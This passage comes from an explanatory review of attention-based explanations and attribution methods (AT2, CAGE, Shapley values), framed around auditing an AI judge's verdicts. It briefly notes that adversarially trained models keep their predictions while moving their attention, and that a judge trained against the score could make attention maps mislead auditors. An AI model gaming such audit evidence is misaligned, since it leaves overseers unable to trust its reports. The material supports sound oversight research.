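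The table gives the average agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Cells with two numbers show one for each of the task's two classes.

| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
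| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

At a tau of 0.37, two words picked at random from a review are in the same order on both lists about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last column is for a feedforward encoder that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information only about its own word. Its attention weights agreed with the gradients far better than the LSTM's did, and it was about as accurate on the classification tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's agreement is weaker because it mixes information from different words.

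Kendall's tau counts every pair of words, so hundreds of irrelevant words in arbitrary order could lower it. That noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet this correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace still acknowledge that attention might agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

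Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, considered only the word that most influenced each prediction. They measured how many words a person would have to check, working down the attention ranking, to reach it. On one of their tasks, attention largely missed the words the model relied on. They then trained the attention to match words that people had marked as the reasons for each label. This improved performance by 4 to 8 points and made the attention more faithful, at least where the marked passages were short. The match between attention weights and influence therefore depends partly on training, which can also weaken that match and hide what a model relies on.

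### Changing the weights and keeping the prediction

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to give different predictions. To test this, they kept a text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The median change in that probability after shuffling was 0.006. Across the datasets, many predictions barely changed even when one word had most of the weight before shuffling.

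They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In the film review, it found weights concentrated on "was" that still gave a prediction of 0.01.

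Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes, probably because a few words in the notes are nearly enough to identify it. When the model predicted no diabetes, changing the weights had as little effect on the output as in the other tasks.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the weights can matter so little. The classifier multiplies the averaged hidden state by a list of learned numbers *w* and adds a constant *b*. Because the weights add up to 1, the result can also be written as an average of separate scores:

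$$w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b \;=\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Each term in brackets is the score the text would get if all the attention went to word *i*. Suppose these scores are 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for a four-word text. Any attention weights will then give a result between 4.9 and 5.2. If the scores were 5, 0, 0 and 0, the result could fall anywhere from 0 to 5, depending on the first word's weight.

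Ordinary LSTMs were close to the first case. On a task that sorts news into world and business stories, a single word's hidden state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89 on average. The prediction was therefore already present at nearly every position before the attention layer. When Tutek and Šnajder penalised hidden states for differing from the representations of their own words, that average fell to 0.62. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false ones) by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while performance without shuffling dropped by only about a point.

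A prediction that stays the same when the attention weights are shuffled may still depend entirely on one word, because that word's influence has already spread to the other positions. The shuffling test therefore can't show that a model didn't use the word "waste", or that a judge didn't use the 14-day passage.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They examined only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, whatever those states contain. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

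One of their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, assigning attention weights to whole sentences, about six per text. In 8.7% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision and removing a randomly chosen sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases, so when only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the higher-weighted sentence. In 89.6% of cases, however, neither removal changed the decision. Some of this is due to redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

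To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items from the top of the ranking until the decision flipped, then compared the number of removals across different rankings. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order but often lost to ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some models that attended to hundreds of separate words, the decision didn't flip until most of those words were removed.

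The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when it mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation results convincing but object to the alternative weights for two reasons.

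A trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the model learned to work with that component. Jain and Wallace disconnected the two and searched for new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that any model would produce the weights they found. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter say they are not surprised that a search with so much freedom succeeded.

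Their other reason is that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They hold that people use attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses this argument to defend attention scores over the sentences of a legal case, and then sensibly checks the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences.

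Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether models needed learned attention by freezing the attention at equal weights and retraining. F1 barely changed on two news-related tasks (0.964 to 0.960, and 0.942 to 0.934), so those tasks provide little evidence for or against attention as an explanation. In the paper's words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell more for film reviews (0.902 to 0.879), anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

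They trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. The attention weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied widely on hospital notes without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace produced for those notes are less impressive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere, rather than choosing weights separately for each text. This largely worked. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's F1 of 0.905, while its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate on most of the datasets, but they found that the text-by-text search had made it look much easier than it is.

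In one test, a simple network that processes each word separately was trained to classify the texts using fixed word weights. If the weights mark important words, they should help a model that can't see context. The table shows the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
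| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped on every task, and on three of the four the adversary's weights were much worse. The exception was anemia, possibly because the adversary's weights there differed less from the original ones. The test shows that ordinary training puts real information about the words into the weights, but it doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful. The film-review adversary used its strange weights and was just as accurate as the original, so a map of them would accurately show its attention but would be a poor guide to which words matter.

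### What the three papers support

The objection that the model never produces the alternative weights is reasonable, and Jain and Wallace concede that the attention component might assign them a very low probability. It is a good reason to reject the idea that the map with "was" explains the film review's prediction as well as the map with "waste" does. But it doesn't justify the stronger claim that the prediction was negative because the original map put the weight on "waste". In the experiment, the model's own hidden states and classifier produced the same prediction under nearly any weights.

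Readers can take three different claims from this dispute, and the evidence for them is unequal.

For most of these models and datasets, the weights are not the unique explanation of a prediction. Both sides found very different weights that gave the same output, and Tutek and Šnajder's average shows how that happens. This is a modest claim, though, because many audits could use one of several explanations, provided it is true.

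The claim that attention weights don't track influence is only partly right. The weights track it weakly in LSTMs, where gradients do better, and fairly well in models that barely mix information between words before the attention layer. This claim matters most to an auditor, who would take a high weight on the 14-day passage as a sign that the passage affected the verdict.

The weights in these models do carry some information. The top weight usually mattered more than a random one, and the LSTM's weights improved a separate network. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which is about right.

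### A weight has no sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, raised a problem that the 2019 papers had mostly not addressed. Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight doesn't show whether a word supported the output or counted against it. In a review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage", both phrases may get high weights, although only "horrible garbage" supports the prediction "negative".

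Liu and colleagues' test removes the input feature with the highest score, then measures the model's confidence in its original prediction. A positive score implies that the feature supports the prediction, so removing it should lower confidence. The test counts a rise as a violation. They ran it on nine datasets, removing features in three ways and averaging the results.

On models with one attention layer, the top feature by raw attention had the wrong sign in 30.9% of cases, against 42.5% for random scores. On two transformers that answer questions about images, the rate was 45.4% for raw attention from the last layer and 46.8% for random scores, so attention was barely better than chance at indicating direction. It was more informative about size, with a rank correlation of 0.36 with the amount by which the output changed, compared with zero for random scores. Multiplying each weight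 by its gradient, which does have a sign, cut the wrong-sign rate to 6.9% on the simpler models and 28.7% on the transformers.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to certify. Suppose the shop's terms also say that most goods can be returned within 30 days, and the judge gives that sentence the highest weight. The sentence pushes the judge towards "supported", so removing it would make the judge more confident in "unsupported", and Liu and colleagues would record a violation. But a careful judge ought to consider that sentence before finding that the rule on headphones overrides it. The missing sign is therefore a serious objection to reading the map as a list of reasons for the verdict, but not to the claim that the judge used a passage.

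### Whether maps help people

Even an imperfect attention map might help people decide when to rely on a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 students in nine groups. Eight groups each saw a bird-recognition model's predictions with one kind of explanation, and the ninth saw the predictions alone. The students then judged which images the model would get right.

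The five groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation. Groups that saw which concepts had mattered, or what change to the image would have produced a different answer, did better. They also rated the usefulness of their explanations above 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the heat maps got about 2.

Despite the paper's title, none of the heat maps showed attention weights. The model, VGG-16, has no attention layer of the kind described here, and the maps came from gradients and similar attribution methods. The study had only about 20 students per group, so it could also have missed a small benefit. It is fair evidence that highlighting alone doesn't teach people when an image classifier will fail, but it provides little evidence about attention in language models, and an auditor shouldn't cite it for that purpose.

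### From one attention layer to dozens

Serrano and Smith tested only final attention layers and warned that models with many attention heads might behave differently. Nobody can directly repeat the 2019 experiments on the shop's judge, because it has no single set of attention weights to shuffle. Changing one layer's weights leaves the others in place, and shuffling every layer at once would probably break the model.

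Transformers share the cause of this problem. Attention weights became less informative the more a model had already mixed information between words, and a transformer mixes it again in every layer. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder stacked more LSTM layers under the attention. Shuffling the attention weights reduced F1 on film reviews by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Liu and colleagues also found more sign violations as they added layers.

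Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a model closer to modern ones, adding one attention layer on top of BERT, an early transformer. They removed words from the text itself. Deleting the most-attended word flipped 4.8% of BERT's decisions, compared with 9.3% for a convolutional network, which mixes only nearby words. When they deleted words in order from most to least attended, they had to remove 59% of the words on average to flip a BERT decision. The attention weights came from the added layer, so the result doesn't cover the attention heads inside BERT.

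Experiments on language models have given similar results so far. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased four small models' attention to punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve overall in any of the models, although replacing such words in the text had affected predictions. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances and measured its effect on predictions at longer ones.

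*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether it obeyed or not, so an auditor with only those averages could not have told the failures from the successes. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text in 36 matched cases, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. However, both studies averaged attention over heads, which can hide a specialised head.

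Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention maps are good for forming hypotheses, but only interventions can confirm them. Most of this evidence supports that conclusion.

The diabetes results suggest where those hypotheses are likely to be best. A diagnosis of diabetes rests on a few telling words, and the weights mattered most in those cases. The shop's verdict of "unsupported" is similar because it rests on one short passage. A verdict of "no problem found" is more like a note without diabetes, since nothing in the text stands out as the reason for it. In the 2019 experiments, the weights for such notes changed from one training run to the next. Nobody in this dispute tested whether evaluators behave similarly, but if they do, attention maps will be least informative for "no problem found", the verdict that a monitor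 issues most often.

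## Fitting attention scores to the measured effect of removing text

Averaging a judge's 1,024 attention heads weights them equally, even though some follow the text the model is using and others mostly attend to sinks. *RCStat* (2025) measured how much the choice of heads matters for tracing an answer back to the chunk of text it came from. On one benchmark, using only the best-ranked heads raised accuracy by 3% compared with using all of them, while using only the worst-ranked heads lowered it by 61%. On another, the worst-ranked heads scored 2.8%, close to random guessing. Using all the heads worked fairly well on these benchmarks, but an auditor who used only the worst-ranked ones would have learned very little about where the answers came from.

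An auditor can remove some text, measure how much the output changes, and rely on the attention heads whose scores would have predicted the change. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this idea in a method called AT2 (Attribution with Attention). AT2 is probably the strongest case for attention evidence because it replaces the assumption that attention reflects influence with a fitted relationship that anyone with the model can test.

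### Learning a coefficient for each head

AT2 learns from ablations, which here means hiding parts of the input and measuring the effect.

1. Divide the input into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages, and choose the piece of output to explain. For the shop's judge, that is the word "unsupported".
2. Hide a random selection of the sources, giving each a 50% chance. A mask hides their tokens in every head and layer, so no relay can carry their content to the output.
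3. Record the probability that the model now gives to the same output. Repeat with other random selections, 32 per example.
4. Do this for 2,000 examples, then fit one coefficient for each head, so that its attention on the intact input helps to predict the recorded probabilities.
5. For a new output, combine the attention weights from an ordinary run using these coefficients. This step removes no text.

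The score for source $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient of head *h* in layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is that head's total attention on the source's tokens, averaged over the output tokens.

Suppose a judge had only two heads, with coefficients of 8 and 0.1. The first puts 0.40 of its attention on the 14-day passage and 0.02 on the heading "Returns". The second puts 0.01 on the passage and 0.60 on the heading. Average attention is 0.205 for the passage and 0.31 for the heading, so an averaged map would highlight the heading. AT2 would score the passage at 8 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.2, and the heading at 8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.22.

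Coefficients can be negative, so AT2 can give a source a negative score, which raw attention can't do. But each head has the same coefficient for every text. If one head attends to both the 14-day passage and the general 30-day rule, its attention adds to both scores, even though the two passages push the verdict in opposite directions.

The scores also have no fixed unit. AT2 fits its coefficients by maximising the correlation between predicted and measured effects within each example, and correlation ignores scale. The passage's score of 3.2 means it should matter much more than the heading in this file. It doesn't predict how far the judge's score for "unsupported" would fall if the passage were removed, and Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires that kind of prediction. The fitting also doesn't make scores from different verdicts comparable, so a passing mark such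 as "at least 2" would need its own calibration.

### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples with two measures. The first, top-*k* drop, is the fall in the output's log-probability after hiding the *k* sources with the highest scores:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

If hiding the top source lowers the probability of "unsupported" from 0.99 to 0.40, the top-1 drop in log probability is 0.91. A method that ranked a less important source first would get a smaller drop. The published tests hid the top five sources.

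The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the whole set of scores predicts the effects of removing text. It is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured results of many random ablations, where each prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources left in. In this invented case, the delivery rule has a score of 0.1.

| Sources left in | Sum of scores | Probability of "unsupported" |
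|---|---|---|
| Passage and heading | 3.42 | 0.98 |
| Passage and delivery rule | 3.30 | 0.99 |
| Heading and delivery rule | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Delivery rule only | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Only the top two rows are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the last two probabilities were 0.97 and 0.96, although the passage would then hardly matter. An auditor who reports an LDS should therefore report the size of the drop as well.

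Both measures use the effect of removing text as the ground truth. They can therefore miss a supporting passage that the file repeats elsewhere. They can also miss one whose content the model already learned in training, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*.

### How well AT2 predicts the effects

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied texts, with 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as direct ablation, which hides many selections of each example's text and then fits a separate linear model to that example. On Phi-3.5-mini, averaged attention did quite poorly but AT2 still matched direct ablation, so the attention weights contained information that averaging had lost.

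In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, based on a report of an American football game. Its answer listed the kicks as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaged attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token, but AT2 and direct ablation both picked out tokens related to the answer.

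Cohen-Wang and colleagues also asked the model to answer again using only the passages that AT2 ranked highest, which improved its answers to questions that needed facts from two passages. This check is useful because it compares the answers with correct ones, so it doesn't depend on predicting the effect of removing text.

Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so an auditor whose files vary may not need to relearn them for each task. But the largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini, while those in Llama-3.1-8B were more evenly spread, so an auditor can't reuse coefficients learned from another judge.

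Fitting the coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the text through the model). After that, scoring an output takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Direct ablation takes at least 32 passes per output to reach similar quality.

AT2 adds up the scores of separate sources, so it can't represent a conflict between two of them, such as "14" in the terms and "30" in the draft. This limitation matters more for verdicts than for summaries.

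The other limitation is that attention affects the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model produces. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that is split between "cat" and "dog" and attends to text relevant to both. In a close case, a judge might attend to evidence for both "supported" and "unsupported", and an attention-based score could credit both sets of evidence for whichever verdict the judge gave.

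### Citations from a single head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, a 2026 submission, uses less compute because it needs no ablations. It selects one "retrieval head", a head that tends to attend to the text a model is drawing on, using answers to questions about 200 long documents. For each clause of an answer, a separate model finds the source sentence closest in meaning. A head gains credit when it attends most strongly to that sentence, and loses credit when it concentrates on one sentence even though none matches the clause.

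The chosen head then supplies citations for new answers. While the model writes a clause, software adds up the head's attention on each source sentence and measures how widely that attention is spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts the spread from the largest share of attention on any one sentence, and gives a citation only if the result is above -0.7. If the attention were spread evenly over 100 sentences, the result would be 0.01 - 1 = -0.99, and the clause would get no citation. Being able to withhold a citation is useful because an ordinary attention map always has a brightest spot, even if it is meaningless.

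On a benchmark of long documents, these citations had an F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 across four models. Matching clauses to source sentences by meaning scored 65.8 to 68.2, and asking GPT-4o to write citations scored 65.6. One of the four models, LongCite-8B, is trained to write its own citations, but those scored 72.0, compared with 86.4 for the citations from its attention. On another of the four, using the ten best heads instead of the single best head lowered F1 from 82.7 to 81.2.

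This is an impressive way to find supporting text, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on that text. GPT-4o graded each citation by whether the cited sentence supported the statement, and nobody removed the sentence to see if the answer changed. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call evidence corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it affected the output. The retrieval head was selected for attending to sentences that match the answer's meaning, so its attention maps will tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

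Buchmann and Gurevych tested attention-based citations on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. On two datasets held back for testing transfer, these citations improved on the ones the models wrote themselves by at least 10% on average. They partly failed when the answer required complex reasoning or was short and not copied from the text. A one-word verdict is usually not copied from the text, so an auditor has more reason for concern than the headline scores indicate.

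### Attention that persists across layers

Lan and colleagues' Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), which easily beat rollout at finding answers in a text, also needs no fitting. It scales each of a token's largest weights by 0.8 and adds 0.2, then multiplies the results across the layers.

The added 0.2 prevents a single layer with no attention to a token from reducing that token's whole score to zero. In a two-layer model, a token with attention weights of 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.20 = 0.18, while a token with 0.45 in both layers scores 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31. MACS therefore gives a higher score to attention spread evenly across layers than to attention concentrated in one. That could be a disadvantage if one specialised head in one layer retrieves the 14-day passage and the other layers do not attend to it.

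Lan and colleagues tested faithfulness by hiding up to 20% of a text's tokens, starting with either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked tokens, and comparing how well the model preserved its output in each case. The gap between the two cases was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for a more complex method that traces the output backward through the network, 0.082 for rollout and about zero for random scores. MACS slowed the model by 23% and used 11% more memory, compared with 53% and 33% for the more complex method.

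So simple attention scores can track the effect of removing text without any fitted coefficients, at least for Llama 3.1-8B on passages that averaged 169 tokens. Their advantage over rollout at finding the answer is a less reliable guide to audits, because Lan and colleagues scored each method on each question at the output step where it located the answer best, and finding that step required knowing the answer. A judge that gives a one-word verdict also has only one output step to choose from.

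### Evaluators that reason before the verdict

Ablations, like attention maps, can mislead when a judge writes out its reasons and then relies on them for its verdict, because a passage the judge used can have an ablation score close to zero. If the auditor hides the 14-day passage but leaves in a sentence from the judge's reasons such as "the terms allow only 14 days, but the reply promises 30", the verdict probably won't change. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes the same problem within the reasoning, where omitting one segment typically has little effect on the final answer as long as the later text stays intact.

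#### Attributing the answer to the reasoning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended AT2 to this case by treating parts of the model's written reasoning as sources. They called this thought attribution and tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on questions about supplied paragraphs and on opinion questions. AT2 again beat averaged attention and gradients, and nearly matched direct ablation.

In one of their examples, the model answered that religious freedom is very important for a country because it fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 and direct ablation both attributed this answer to the places in the reasoning that contained almost the same words. That is probably correct but not very informative. For the shop's judge, the equivalent result would be that "unsupported" came from the sentence comparing 14 days with 30, and the auditor would still have to find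 out where that sentence came from.

#### Following influence back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, starts with any existing attribution method and scores each generated sentence against everything before it, including the earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. These numbers form a matrix *A*, and the total influence along all routes is

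$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the judge's sentence of reasoning gets 0.7 of its influence from the 14-day passage and 0.3 from the rest of the prompt. The verdict gets 0.8 of its influence from that sentence, 0.05 directly from the passage and 0.15 directly from the rest of the prompt. The passage seems unimportant if we count only its direct influence. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the reasoning sentence, so the passage gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.61 and the rest of the prompt gets 0.39.

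Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct-only attribution on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The tasks were listing facts from a prompt, solving maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, and answering questions that took several steps. On the maths problems, CAGE spread credit over the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The main faithfulness tests removed prompt sentences in order of their attribution scores. CAGE did better in all 80 of these comparisons, with an average improvement of 11% on the fact-listing and question-answering tasks and 16% on the maths problems.

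The graph improved the attention-based version, but it still did worse than the versions based on removal. In one test with Llama 3 8B, where lower scores are better, the graph improved a method that combined attention with gradients from 0.470 to 0.418, and a method based on removing sentences from 0.341 to 0.307. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with AT2, so it is unclear whether fitted attention would close that gap.

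Two of CAGE's assumptions would cause problems in an audit. The influences must add up to 1, so the prompt receives all the credit even when the judge answered from its training. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, so a passage that counted against the verdict gets no credit. The general 30-day rule could therefore disappear from the map even if the judge considered it carefully.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate the links between reasoning steps. It intervenes on the steps and fits equations that predict how the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones. The method's scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives on five datasets and four reasoning models. The results also suggest that models may refer back to their input in the middle and later stages of reasoning, which an audit of only the first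 sentences of a judge's reasoning could miss.

#### A test with legal verdicts

The study closest to an evaluator's work found a much weaker connection. In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had language models reason about invented criminal cases and decide "guilty" or "innocent". In one case, the police found 47 grams of cocaine, the law presumed intent to sell above 28 grams, and the defendant claimed it was for personal use. To measure how important a sentence of the reasoning was, the researchers replaced it with another that the model might have written, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the verdict changed.

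Average attention correlated only weakly with this importance (0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The models attended mainly to recent sentences, and most of the important ones received less attention than average. The sentence with the verdict did not clearly attend to the important sentences either, except in a few hand-picked cases.

This was a five-day training project, and the attention results seem to come largely from a small replication with five cases and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. JeaniceK and colleagues say the correlation may be weak because they had too little data. They also averaged the attention over each sentence without fitting any coefficients, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already found that averages can be poor. The study therefore gives reason for caution about raw attention maps of a verdict, but it doesn't contradict the results for AT2.

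Another of their experiments supports the idea behind CAGE. Hiding a fact from the indictment mainly affected the reasoning sentences that restated it. Facts seem to enter the reasoning as restatements, which later sentences can draw on instead of the original. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest hiding the restatements together with the fact to see what the model inferred from it, but they did not have time to try this.

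### Using a fitted score in an audit

After calibration, the auditor can report how well, for new verdicts from this judge, the attention scores predicted the measured effects of hiding text, using LDS and top-*k* drop. This makes it possible to check the inference that a verdict depended on the text a head attended to, which an ordinary attention map leaves to the reader.

The prediction holds only for the model that supplied the ablations, so a new version of the judge needs new coefficients. It also assumes that the files under audit resemble those used for fitting. AT2's coefficients, fitted on general instructions, also worked on particular tasks, but in all of those tasks the model wrote sentences about a text, which is quite different from choosing between "supported" and "unsupported". Finally, the prediction assumes that nobody has trained the judge against the score, for instance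 by teaching the heads with large coefficients to attend to the expected passage.

The ablations used to fit AT2 also differ from the one the auditor cares about. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always trained AT2 with single tokens as sources, so each training run hid about half of the tokens at random. The auditor wants to know what happens when one 40-token passage is removed and the rest remains. The top-5 tests provide some reassurance, since AT2 still did well when only a few sources were hidden at a time.

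None of these methods has been validated on the verdicts of AI judges. AT2 was tested on summaries, questions and opinions; the retrieval-head citations and MACS on answers and summaries; and CAGE on facts, maths and questions. The legal study involved verdicts, but it tested uncalibrated attention.

An auditor could validate the fitted scores directly by taking several hundred of the judge's verdicts, hiding the target passage in each case, having the judge write its reasoning again, and recording whether the verdict changed. Comparing the results with the scores would give a false-pass rate (how often a passage with a high score made no difference) and a false-alarm rate (how often a passage with a low score did make a difference). Both rates would count a verdict as dependent on a passage if hiding the passage changed the verdict.

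An auditor who already has a target passage, though, can hide it and get a one-word verdict with only one extra forward pass. Fitting AT2 takes 64,000 passes, after which each verdict takes less than half a pass, so it would start to save computing time between 64,000 and 128,000 verdicts. If the auditor wants a score for every sentence in the file, direct ablation needs at least 32 passes per verdict, and AT2 starts to save time after about 2,000 verdicts. AT2 is therefore probably most useful for screening large numbers of verdicts for those in which the expected passage scores low, which the auditor can then test by removing text.

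## Testing attribution methods where the relevant text is known

AT2 is one of many ways to score a judge's input, and different methods often disagree about the same verdict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary file, so researchers build files in which only one passage contains the answer and check which methods find that passage.

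### How the methods assign scores

Suppose $f(x)$ is the judge's score for "unsupported" and $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token *i* at the input. Gradient times input multiplies those numbers by the gradient of the score with respect to them, and adds up the products:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which carries the gradients from the output back to the input. The gradient only describes tiny changes, though. As Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out, it can be zero even when a larger change to the token would change the output. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a line from a baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros, to the real one:

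$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

Software approximates the integral with perhaps 20 points, so it costs about 20 times as much.

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. If unit *i* contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit *j* in the next layer, its share is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

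For example, if two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they get relevances of 6 and 2. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. This method also takes one forward and one backward pass.

Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output. The simplest, leave-one-out, computes $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$ for each piece of text $i$. This takes a forward pass for every piece, so scoring all the tokens in the shop's file takes 3,000 passes.

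Shapley values come from game theory. They average the effect of adding piece *i* to every possible selection *S* of the other pieces:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of pieces and $v(S)$ is the output when only the pieces in *S* are present. The number of selections doubles with each extra piece, so software has to estimate the average from a sample.

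Suppose the score for "unsupported" is 4 when the file contains both "14" and "30", and 0 when either is missing. Leave-one-out gives 4 to each number, for a total of 8, while Shapley values give 2 to each. Both results are correct, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one number and Shapley values divide the score fairly between the two.

Shapley values also depend on what replaces a "missing" piece of the input. Sarpong and Commey list several options, including a fixed substitute, random substitutes, and values typical given the remaining pieces. The last two agree only if the pieces are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. Two auditors could therefore both report "Shapley values" for the same verdict but get different attribution maps. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they offer a ten-item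 checklist for reporting them.

### A password hidden in irrelevant text

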